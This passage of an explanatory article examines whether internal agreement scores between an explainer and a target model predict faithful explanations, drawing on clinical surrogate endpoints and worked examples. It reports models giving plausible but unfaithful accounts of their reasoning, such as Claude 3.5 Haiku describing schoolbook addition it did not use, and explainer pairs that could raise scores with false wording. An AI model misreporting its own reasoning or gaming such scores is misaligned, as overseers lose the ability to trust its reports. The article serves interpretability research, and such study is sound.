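# Internal agreement between an explainer and a model as a surrogate for faithful explanation

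## Explainers, internal signals and surrogate endpoints

An explainer is a system that describes, in words or some other readable form, what an artificial neural network (the target model) is computing. The explainer may be the target model itself, a trained copy of it, or a different model. Researchers want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the target model computes or what drives its output, but testing for faithfulness takes a lot of work. Many projects therefore rely on an internal agreement score, which is easier to compute and measures how well signals inside the explainer match signals inside the target model.

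In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an easy measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. Some drugs have improved a surrogate endpoint but harmed patients, and those cases are useful for judging explainers.

### Layers, activations and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation) and produces new tokens one at a time. Between the input and the output there are only numbers, called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces as long lists.

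Most current language models are transformers, which pass the numbers through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the two main components. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information within each position. Each component adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each residual stream vector has 4,096 entries, and a prompt of a hundred tokens produces several thousand such vectors.

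Nobody can read a vector like that directly. The simplest tool for extracting information from it is a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that reads one piece of information from activations. A researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels and finds the weighted sum of entries that best separates the labels. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, fitted a probe to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. It also detects only the information that the researcher chose to look for.

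### The main kinds of explainer

The easiest explainer to use is the target model itself, because a user can just ask it how it reached an answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to make such replies more reliable through training. They kept the target model fixed and fine-tuned explainers, some of them copies of the target, on three kinds of question. The first is which inputs activate a given direction inside the target. If the direction responds strongly to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good explanation is "city names". The other two are how changing an activation affects the output, and how removing part of the prompt affects it. The researchers concede that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, because fine-tuning changes the copy but not the target.

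A trained reader of activations takes a vector and produces text. The main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA) from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English text, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Denamganaï compares NLAs with the Activation Oracle, a single fine-tuned copy of the target model that answers questions about an activation placed in its prompt. It is trained on questions with known answers, with no reconstruction step. The logit lens, an older method, needs no training. It applies the target model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the most likely tokens.

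Some explainers are separate, simplified models. LIME, a widely used method, approximates the target model's behaviour around one input with a model simple enough for a person to read. It varies the input, records the target's outputs and fits the simple model to them.

A hypothesised circuit is a claim that certain internal parts of a model, connected in a certain way, produce a certain output. To find circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable replacement for part of the network. They then traced which of the replacement's 30 million features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because they trace these influences in the replacement, they treat the result as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

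Below, "surrogate" refers only to a surrogate endpoint, which is a stand-in measurement. Papers on LIME use the word for the simplified model, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an open model that researchers study in place of a closed one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) set out the distinction in terms that later work has kept, and argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Such an explanation can mislead readers who would be wary of a garbled one.

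Lindsey and colleagues give a small, clear example. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got there, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The trace of its internals instead showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum, and another working out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. The written explanation is convincing because its arithmetic is correct, but it describes a procedure that did not appear in the trace.

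Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process. The trace is only a hypothesis, but an intervention gives it some support. The same "6 plus 9" features were active when the model had to complete the year in a journal citation. Swapping in the "9 plus 9" features changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as the hypothesis predicted.

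### Why checking is expensive and a match is tempting

Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). Many of these proxies intervene on the model or its input. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input ("Paris is the capital of"), replaces one of its activations with the corresponding activation from another input ("Rome is the capital of") and looks for a change in the output. In input ablation, the researcher deletes part of the prompt and runs the model again. Each run tests one claim about one location on one input, but a paragraph of explanation can contain half a dozen claims, and there are thousands of locations to test.

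Circuits take even longer to analyze because a person has to interpret them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Li's *Introspective Interpretability* describes the whole field as a trade-off between scalability and rigor. Asking a model to explain itself scales well but doesn't guarantee faithfulness, manual circuit analysis is rigorous but slow, and trained explainers fall somewhere in between.

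An agreement score takes very little work by comparison. For an NLA, software generates the text, rebuilds the vector from it and compares the result with the original, so no person has to decide what the explanation means.

There are also decent reasons to expect the score to track faithfulness. The false account of 36+59 could have come from any arithmetic textbook, without access to the model's internals, whereas a text from which a reconstructor can rebuild an activation must carry some information about that activation. Li also argues that a model explaining itself can reuse mechanisms it already has, while an outside explainer has to learn how the target's representations line up with its own. This reasoning leads to what Li and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain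 them.

This evidence shows only that the explainer draws on information from the target, not that what it writes is true. Denamganaï proves that consistently relabelling the words can leave every reconstruction score unchanged while changing the claims a reader takes from them. Averages can also mislead. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a simplified model agreed well with its target across a neighbourhood of inputs but markedly less well near the input it was meant to explain.

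Similar internal signals don't establish that an explanation is faithful either. Chlenski and colleagues compared five open models on yes-or-no reading questions, using r², the share of variation in one model's signal that another's accounts for. The median r² between pairs of models was 0.90 for attention patterns but only 0.40 for the effect on the answer of deleting each sentence of the prompt. These comparisons are between target models and don't test an explainer, but they show that close agreement on one internal signal can occur with much weaker agreement on what drives the output.

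### Blood pressure and stroke

Clinical trials faced this problem long before researchers began scoring explainers. The US FDA's public guide *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* describes clinical outcomes, the true endpoints, as direct measures of whether people feel or function better, or live longer. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that trials use in place of a clinical outcome, often because the outcome would take a very long time to study. According to the guide, surrogate endpoints supported 45 percent of the agency's new drug approvals from 2010 to 2012.

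Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate endpoint. Strokes are rare enough that a trial has to follow many patients for several years to count them, while a blood pressure reading takes a minute. Because enough trials have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) lowers the risk of stroke, new trials can measure blood pressure alone.

Even so, blood pressure is a weaker surrogate for stroke than its reputation suggests. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, pooled 18 trials of blood pressure drugs to test how well a drug's effect on pressure predicted its effect on strokes. Differences in systolic reduction accounted for 41 percent of the variation in stroke benefit between trials, and differences in diastolic reduction for 64 percent. They calculated that a new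 drug would have to lower systolic pressure by at least 7.1 mmHg more than the control treatment before one could confidently predict any reduction in strokes. They could not calculate such a threshold for deaths from all causes. Blood pressure is a fairly good surrogate for stroke, but that doesn't make it a good surrogate for other outcomes that matter to patients.

### The correspondence with explainers

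The same scheme carries over to explainers as follows.

| In a clinical trial | Blood pressure example | In explainer evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | One person with high blood pressure | One explanation |
| Treatment | A new drug | A change to the explainer or its training |
| Trial | The drug against a placebo | One explainer comparison: two explainers or training recipes, tested on the same target model and questions |
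| Surrogate endpoint | Fall in systolic pressure | Internal agreement score |
| True endpoint | Stroke | Faithfulness, as measured by a stated test |

This table applies the clinical method and is not a published result about explainers. There is a close precedent in software. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) treats each change to a product built on a language model as a trial. The surrogate is the change's effect on an automatic test before release, and the true endpoint is its effect on real users.

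The analogy is better than one might expect in one respect, because a researcher can compute an explanation's agreement score and then test the same explanation for faithfulness. In Schultzberg's setting, no single unit has both numbers, since the automatic test scores a model's outputs and the live experiment measures people. The analogy is weaker at the true endpoint. Doctors can count strokes, whereas tests of faithfulness don't always agree with one another. Sun trained models to do better on one faithfulness measure for written reasoning and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. A claim that the agreement score predicts faithfulness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which test of faithfulness was used.

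People tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether a high score shows that a particular explanation is faithful. The second is whether a change that raises the score makes explanations more faithful.

Someone auditing a model with a single explanation needs to know whether that explanation's score predicts its faithfulness. The evidence is a set of explanations from one explainer, each with its score and measured faithfulness. Statisticians call a reliable link between the two individual-level surrogacy. A developer choosing between two training recipes needs to know whether a change that raises the average score also raises average faithfulness. The evidence for this is a set of comparisons between explainers, each contributing one difference in average score and one in average faithfulness. A reliable link between these differences is trial-level surrogacy.

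An NLA's score can help identify which explanations are true even if raising the score doesn't make them truer. Suppose an NLA scores high on simple passages, where its explanations are mostly true, and low on difficult ones, where they are mostly false. Its score is then a useful guide to individual explanations. Further training could still raise every score without making the explanations any truer, if the verbalizer and the reconstructor learned to pass information through wording whose literal meaning is false.

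A similar failure has occurred in medicine. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* recounts that frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack strongly predict sudden death, but three drugs that suppressed the extra beats all markedly increased mortality in randomised trials. The group concludes that correlation across individuals is necessary but not sufficient for a valid surrogate. Schultzberg examines a stricter condition than correlation, a formal version of individual-level surrogacy under which the outcome depends on the treatment only through the surrogate. He proves that this condition can hold within every trial even when the effects on the surrogate give no information about the effects on the outcome, and that it can fail within every trial even when the two effects match exactly.

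## How faithfulness itself is measured

Researchers must choose a test of faithfulness before they can validate an internal agreement score. They can remove parts of the input, change the model's activations, plant a fact or motive in advance, or check whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior.

Researchers usually start from the definition Jacovi and Goldberg gave in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. This definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify what a reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers had mostly devised their own tests, which relied on three assumptions: two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way; a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs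 only if its reasoning is similar; and some parts of the input matter more than others, with each part contributing independently. The first assumption is clearly too strong, since the schoolbook method of adding 36 and 59 gives the same sum as the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku but uses different steps.

Jacovi and Goldberg also ruled out some ways of measuring faithfulness. People can't judge it by reading an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model. Comparing the explanation with the correct answer doesn't work, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the mistake. An explanation that helps its users may also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights are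 unrelated to how it decides.

Every explanation simplifies, so they expected every method to fail on some inputs, and they called for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail. Validating a surrogate also requires grades that vary, because its score can't correlate with faithfulness if every explanation gets the same grade.

### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation describes how a model makes decisions, reading it should help someone guess the model's next decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a score in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

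In their test, the target model reads a short description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Another language model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the target's first answer, and guesses what the target will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the target answers for the second patient, and both guesses are checked against its answer.

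The score, called normalised simulatability gain, is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, predictors were right 70.4 percent of the time without explanations and 81.2 percent with them. The explanations therefore raised accuracy by 10.8 of a possible 29.6 percentage points, a gain of 36.5 percent. A gain of 100 percent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictors less accurate.

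Mayne and colleagues ran the test on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers generated the dilemmas. For the other datasets, they took the second question in each pair from existing entries instead of editing the first, because such edits can describe people who could not exist. When they tried an earlier editing method on the cancer data, it created a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

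They tested 18 target models, which they call reference models: six from the Qwen 3 family, four from Gemma 3, three each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and two from Gemini 3. The strongest were leading models in late 2025. Averaged over five predictors, the gain was positive for all 18, ranging from 11.0 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models had larger gains within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. The gain was 34.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 28.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus had a smaller gain than the smaller Claude Sonnet.

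These averages combine very different results. The gain was 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions but only 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored minus 30.4 percent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

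Among the ten models with a reported rate, between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. This count doesn't exclude cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation, so it may overstate how often explanations caused the errors.

Some of the shortfall arises because target models answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could fully predict. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate the best score possible given this inconsistency. That ceiling was 77.8 percent for Qwen 3 32B, which scored 35.6 percent, and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore has some other cause.

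### Own explanations against borrowed ones

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, even one from a different model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used up to three of the strongest models in each family and excluded predictors related to the models involved.

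| Target model's family | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Advantage of its own, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

Models' own explanations did best in every model family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own written reasoning. But the Gemma models, which don't produce separate reasoning before they answer, also had a small advantage. It shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers included all four Gemma models, but was still statistically distinguishable from zero.

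The advantage is real but small compared with the effect of the borrowed explanations, which produced between 88 and 95 percent of the gain even though they were written without access to the target's internals. An explainer could therefore do quite well on this test by predicting well how language models tend to answer such questions.

The predictors' tendencies probably account for some of the gain as well. Without an explanation, they predicted far too often that the target would change its answer. Qwen 3 32B made this mistake in 38.8 percent of the cases where the target had kept its answer, and in 20.4 percent once it had the explanation. The two strongest predictors made fewer such mistakes without an explanation and improved by only about 5 percentage points overall, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The score therefore depends on the predictor as well as on the explanation.

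Prediction is a good test of an explanation for a user who wants to know how a model will treat the next patient, but a poor test of whether the explanation describes the model's mechanism. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by the schoolbook method would predict its sums correctly as long as the model added correctly, but would be wrong about how it computed them.

### Removing parts of the input

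An older family of tests applies to explanations that identify which parts of an input mattered. The researcher ablates parts of the input and records how much the model's support for its original answer falls. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes tests that penalise an explanation for missing important features from tests that penalise it for marking unimportant ones.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three widely used criteria. Here, s(x) is the model's support for its answer on input x.

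- Sufficiency is s(x) minus the support that remains when the researcher keeps only the selected features. Lower is better, because a small loss means that those features were nearly enough.
- Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the support that remains when the researcher deletes the selected features. Higher is better, because a large loss means that the answer depended on them.
- Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature a numerical importance. The researcher alters the input, uses the importance values to predict the change in support, and squares the difference between the predicted and actual change. Infidelity is the average of these squares, so lower is better.

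The three can give conflicting results for the same explanations, as in an example from the paper's appendix. An input has four features, all switched on, and the model's support for its answer is 20 points. One explanation ranks features 2 and 3 highest, and another ranks features 3 and 4 highest.

| | Features 2 and 3 | Features 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Support with only these features | 7 | 6 |
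| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Support without these features | 5 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

Sufficiency favours features 2 and 3, while comprehensiveness favours features 3 and 4. There is no measurement error here, since every number is exact.

A third explanation does best on infidelity. Switching off the four features one at a time lowers the model's output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points, and an explanation that assigns exactly those values has an infidelity of zero. Yet its top two features, 1 and 2, come last on both of the other criteria, with a sufficiency of 19 and a comprehensiveness of 14. This happens because features 3 and 4 are largely redundant. Switching off feature 3 lowers the output by 2 points and switching off feature 4 lowers it by 1, but switching off both lowers it by 19. A test that switches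 off one feature at a time can't detect this redundancy, which also violates the assumption of independent contributions.

A more general weakness of removal tests is that a sentence with half its words missing is an unusual input for a language model. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out that the model is unlikely to reason about such a sentence as it did about the original. A fall in support may therefore partly reflect the damage to the sentence.

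The tests also need adapting for free-text explanations, because the input may contain no matching words to delete. Sun describes one common substitute, which is to insert a word into the input that changes the model's answer and check whether the new explanation mentions it. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, reword it or replace it with meaningless filler, and then see whether the answer changes.

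Damaging a model's written reasoning tests whether the model uses it to reach an answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this causal faithfulness in a summary of their work on the forum LessWrong. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text describes the decision correctly. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused that answer, but it may still be accurate.

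### Changing the inside of the model

To test a claim about a model's internals, a researcher has to intervene on them. The researcher first turns the claim into a prediction, for example that a particular activation represents "6 plus 9" and that the final digit depends on it. Activation patching then shows whether the output changes as predicted. The citation experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku worked this way, and interchange interventions turn the same idea into a formal criterion.

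A successful intervention is strong evidence because it shows that changing this part of the model changes the output in the expected way. But Sun notes that such tests depend on assumptions about which internal states or concepts are relevant, and that a match with selected signals may capture only part of the computation. A failed intervention is harder to interpret because the activation may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may carry the same information, much as features 3 and 4 compensated for each other.

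A related method changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its written reasoning, and count the step as faithful if the answer changes. Sun cites a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which unlearning irrelevant or scrambled content also changed the scores substantially. The test may therefore partly measure general damage from the unlearning.

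### Planting the answer in advance

All these tests depend on inferences about what the model was doing. Researchers can avoid some of that inference by giving the model a fact or a motive beforehand and checking whether the explainer reports it.

The simplest test adds a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation has omitted something that affected the answer. This test exposed many unfaithful explanations in older models, but it only works on models that are swayed by the cue. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such cues reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sun also cites work suggesting that a model may omit an influential cue because it had too little room to write down all its reasoning,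 rather than to conceal the cue.

Other researchers edit the model or design the task so that they can tell whether an explanation is true. Zaman and Srivastava edited models to produce matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps must have taken place. These designs can catch an explainer that writes something convincing but false, which is hard to do when nobody knows the correct explanation.

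Sun objects that the resulting labels hold only for the particular task and construction. Also, if an explanation contains six claims and the researcher planted only one fact, the other five claims remain unchecked. A fact that someone deliberately trained into a model may also be easier to find than one the model picked up in ordinary training, so success on planted facts could overstate how faithful the explanations are.

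### One correct measure, or several

Given this disagreement, some papers try to determine which metrics to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. *F-Fidelity* (2024) uses a similar idea, damaging an explainer by increasing amounts so that the correct ranking is known in advance.

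Both approaches assume that there is a true ranking to recover. This is reasonable when one explanation is random noise, and a metric that doesn't separate noise from a real explanation should be rejected. The assumption is much less clearly justified in the appendix example. There, we know exactly how the model behaves on all the relevant inputs, but there is still no fact about which pair of features is more faithful until someone defines what selecting a pair means.

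Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published faithfulness criteria in a common form that leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. They conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate, but a highlighted phrase doesn't make a definite claim that could be checked for accuracy. It could mean that the model's answer depends on the phrase, or that the phrase alone would have been enough to produce the answer.

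On this view, an explanation's purpose must determine what it claims. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notices in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by a method that divides the blame for a bad score among the factors. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named. Dividing the blame avoids counting the joint effect twice, but an applicant looking for an error in their credit file would want to know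 which corrections would lower the score most.

Their argument is persuasive for the criteria they cover, but its scope is limited. They consider only explanations that select or weight input features, and their common form admits only tests that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on different inputs, so the eight criteria unsurprisingly share that standard. They mention that a rival conception might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and tests on activations come closer to checking this. The disagreement between behavioural and internal tests may therefore reflect different conceptions of faithfulness, not only details left unspecified in a shared one.

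Training experiments also suggest that faithfulness isn't a single quantity. In Sun's thesis, gains on one measure didn't reliably carry over to others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They had three small open models write several chains of reasoning for each question, scored the chains on one faithfulness measure, trained the models towards the best-scoring chains, and then scored the trained models on the other measures.

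Among the four tests that damage the reasoning, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions, where chance would give about 36. Training on the inserted-mistake test made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a good score on the rewording test requires the answer to stay the same, while the other three tests require it to change. Training on the unlearning test carried over better, with improvements in 47 of 55 cases across the four damage tests and a fifth measure, which compares the input words that drive the answer with those that drive the reasoning. The measures clearly have something in common, but improving one doesn't guarantee that the others improve. These results seem to support Sun and colleagues' recommendation to work out what each measure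 captures and where it fails, and to put less effort into the search for a universal score.

### Claims about the text, the activation and the cause

Free-text explanations make the problem worse, because one paragraph can mix claims that need different tests. Suppose a model reads the record of a 45-year-old patient and answers that she doesn't have heart disease. An explainer might write that the patient is 45, that the model's activation at this point contains her age, and that the model gave that answer because of her age.

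A statement of the patient's age is a claim about the input text, and anyone can check it by reading the record. A statement that the activation contains her age is about the model's internal state, and a probe can test it. A statement that her age led to the answer is causal, and testing it requires changing the age in the record, or the activation that carries it, and running the model again.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The record may mention her cholesterol even though the activation at that point doesn't retain it. The activation may contain her age even though the model based its answer on her chest pain. The model may also represent her age incorrectly, as 65. If an explainer then wrote "the patient is 65", it would be wrong about the record but right about the activation, and a researcher who checked it against the record would penalize a faithful explanation.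 This is why Jacovi and Goldberg didn't want correct answers used as the standard for faithfulness.

An internal agreement score needs separate validation for each kind of claim. Suppose NLA explanations with better reconstructions contained more true statements about the passage the model was reading. An auditor could then reasonably use the reconstruction score to discard explanations that misdescribe the passage. But the same evidence wouldn't justify trusting a high-scoring explanation of why the model gave its answer, because a model can represent a passage accurately and still base its answer on something else.

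## How internal agreement is scored

Some internal agreement scores compare the activations of two networks. Others compare a target model's activation with one rebuilt or predicted from a written explanation. Still others compare which parts of the input matter when a model answers and which matter when it explains. A score can detect a false statement only if the statement changes one of the numbers in its formula, so each score misses a different set of errors.

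### Similarity of activations

An explainer that is itself a neural network has activations of its own, and the most direct score compares them with the target model's activations on the same text. Comparing the vectors entry by entry rarely makes sense. Two networks may use vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the tenth entry can mean different things in each. Researchers can get around this by learning a projection, a matrix Π that converts the target's activations into the explainer's coordinates, and then taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

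cosine similarity = ⟨Πm, e⟩ ÷ (‖Πm‖ × ‖e‖)

Here m is the target's activation and e is the explainer's activation at the same token. The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add", and the double bars mean a vector's length. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Li and colleagues used a similar score to measure how much several candidate explainers resembled the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their formula takes the dot product of two vectors without dividing by their lengths, but they report percentages, so they presumably rescaled the vectors. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 96.6 percent, and a version of the target trained to follow instructions scored 85.3 percent. Llama-3.1-70B scored 21.5 percent after a projection fitted on web text, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.1 percent. The Qwen score is hard to interpret because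 Li and colleagues list a fitted projection only for the 70B model. Without one, two separately trained networks could score near zero even if they held the same information in different coordinates.

The second measure compares the models on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, few of which are active at once. For each feature, it correlates how strongly the two models' activations point in that direction across tokens. Llama-3.1-70B scored 54.3 percent on this measure, more than twice its score on the first, so how similar two models appear depends a good deal on the measure used.

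Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no projection. Roughly speaking, it asks whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar to each other. The researcher runs many inputs through both networks, stacks the activations into matrices X and Y with one row per input, subtracts each column's average, and computes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars now mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if someone rotates all of one network's activations or multiplies them by a constant, and it works on vectors of different lengths. One use is to find which layer of an explainer best corresponds to a given layer of the target.

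CKA gives most weight to whatever makes the activations vary most. Suppose two networks represent the language of the text identically but have nothing in common in how they represent whether the user is lying. If language spreads the activations out ten times as much as lying does, the variances are 100 and 1. The numerator is then 100² = 10,000, the denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001, and CKA is 0.9999. The explainer could represent nothing about lying and still get an almost perfect score. Cosine similarity can also hide a disagreement that affects only a small part of each vector.

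A more basic problem is that neither formula includes the explanation. If two copies of the target model had the same activations on the test text, they would get the same similarity score, even if one wrote careful descriptions and the other answered every question with "city names". Activation similarity therefore can't show which of an explainer's statements to believe, and could at best help someone choose between explainers.

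### Reconstruction

Reconstruction scores do depend on the text. In an NLA, the verbalizer describes an activation h and the reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ from the description. The fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the error from guessing h̄ every time, so an FVE of 0.7 means that the descriptions removed 70 percent of that error.

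Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use FVE to track an NLA's progress through training. FVE is typically around 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage of training on example summaries, and it reaches 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs. The researchers rescale every activation to a length of 1 before computing FVE, so the score does not reflect any information in the activation's original length.

A small example shows how false explanations can get a high FVE. Suppose a model reads medical records, and each of its activations has two entries. The first is 0.96 for an older patient and −0.96 for a younger one. The second is 0.28 if the model is leaning towards a diagnosis of heart disease and −0.28 if it is leaning against. The four combinations are equally common, so the average activation is zero. Every activation has length 1, so the denominator is also 1.

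Now suppose that the explanations always give the patient's age group correctly, but differ in what they say about the model's leaning.

| Statement about the model's leaning | How the reconstructor treats it | Average squared error | FVE | Statements about leaning that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Takes it literally | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Always "towards heart disease" | Takes it literally | 0.157 | 0.84 | 50% |
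| Always "towards heart disease" | Ignores it | 0.078 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Always the opposite of the truth | Reverses it | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In the second row, the reconstruction is perfect for half the records and off by 0.56 for the rest, so the mean squared error is the average of 0 and 0.56², which is 0.157. In the third row, the reconstructor always outputs zero for the second entry, so the squared error is 0.28² = 0.078 on every record. Joint training would push the reconstructor towards the behaviour in the third row, since a sentence that never changes carries no information. The false sentence then adds no error, and FVE is 0.92 because the model's leaning accounts for only 8 percent of the variance. An auditor would probably care more about the leaning than about the patient's age, but FVE gives more weight to the age.

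The last row shows a different failure. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both use "towards" to mean "against", so the reconstruction is perfect even though every statement about the leaning is false. This is a simple case of the relabelling that Denamganaï proved can leave reconstruction scores unchanged.

Some of these problems have appeared in practice. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first training stage in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose. In their finished NLAs, FVE increased through training while the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat. An explanation can also score well by quoting the input, because the quotation can help the reconstructor without describing anything the model did with the input. Their NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences, but they can't copy everything because the explanations are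 under 500 tokens long and the training activations come from longer passages.

### Simulation from a written description

A description of a feature implies a prediction about where the feature will be active. If a feature really represents city names, it should be active at "NYC" in "we'll go visit NYC" and much less active at "visit". To test this, a researcher gives the description and a passage to another language model, called the simulator, which predicts the feature's activation at every token. It might predict 0.1 for "visit" and 0.9 for "NYC". The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values:

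simulation score = average over passages of corr(a, â)

Here a is the list of real activations, one per token, and â is the list of simulated ones. For a feature with direction v, the real activation at a token is ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how far the target's activation vector h extends along v.

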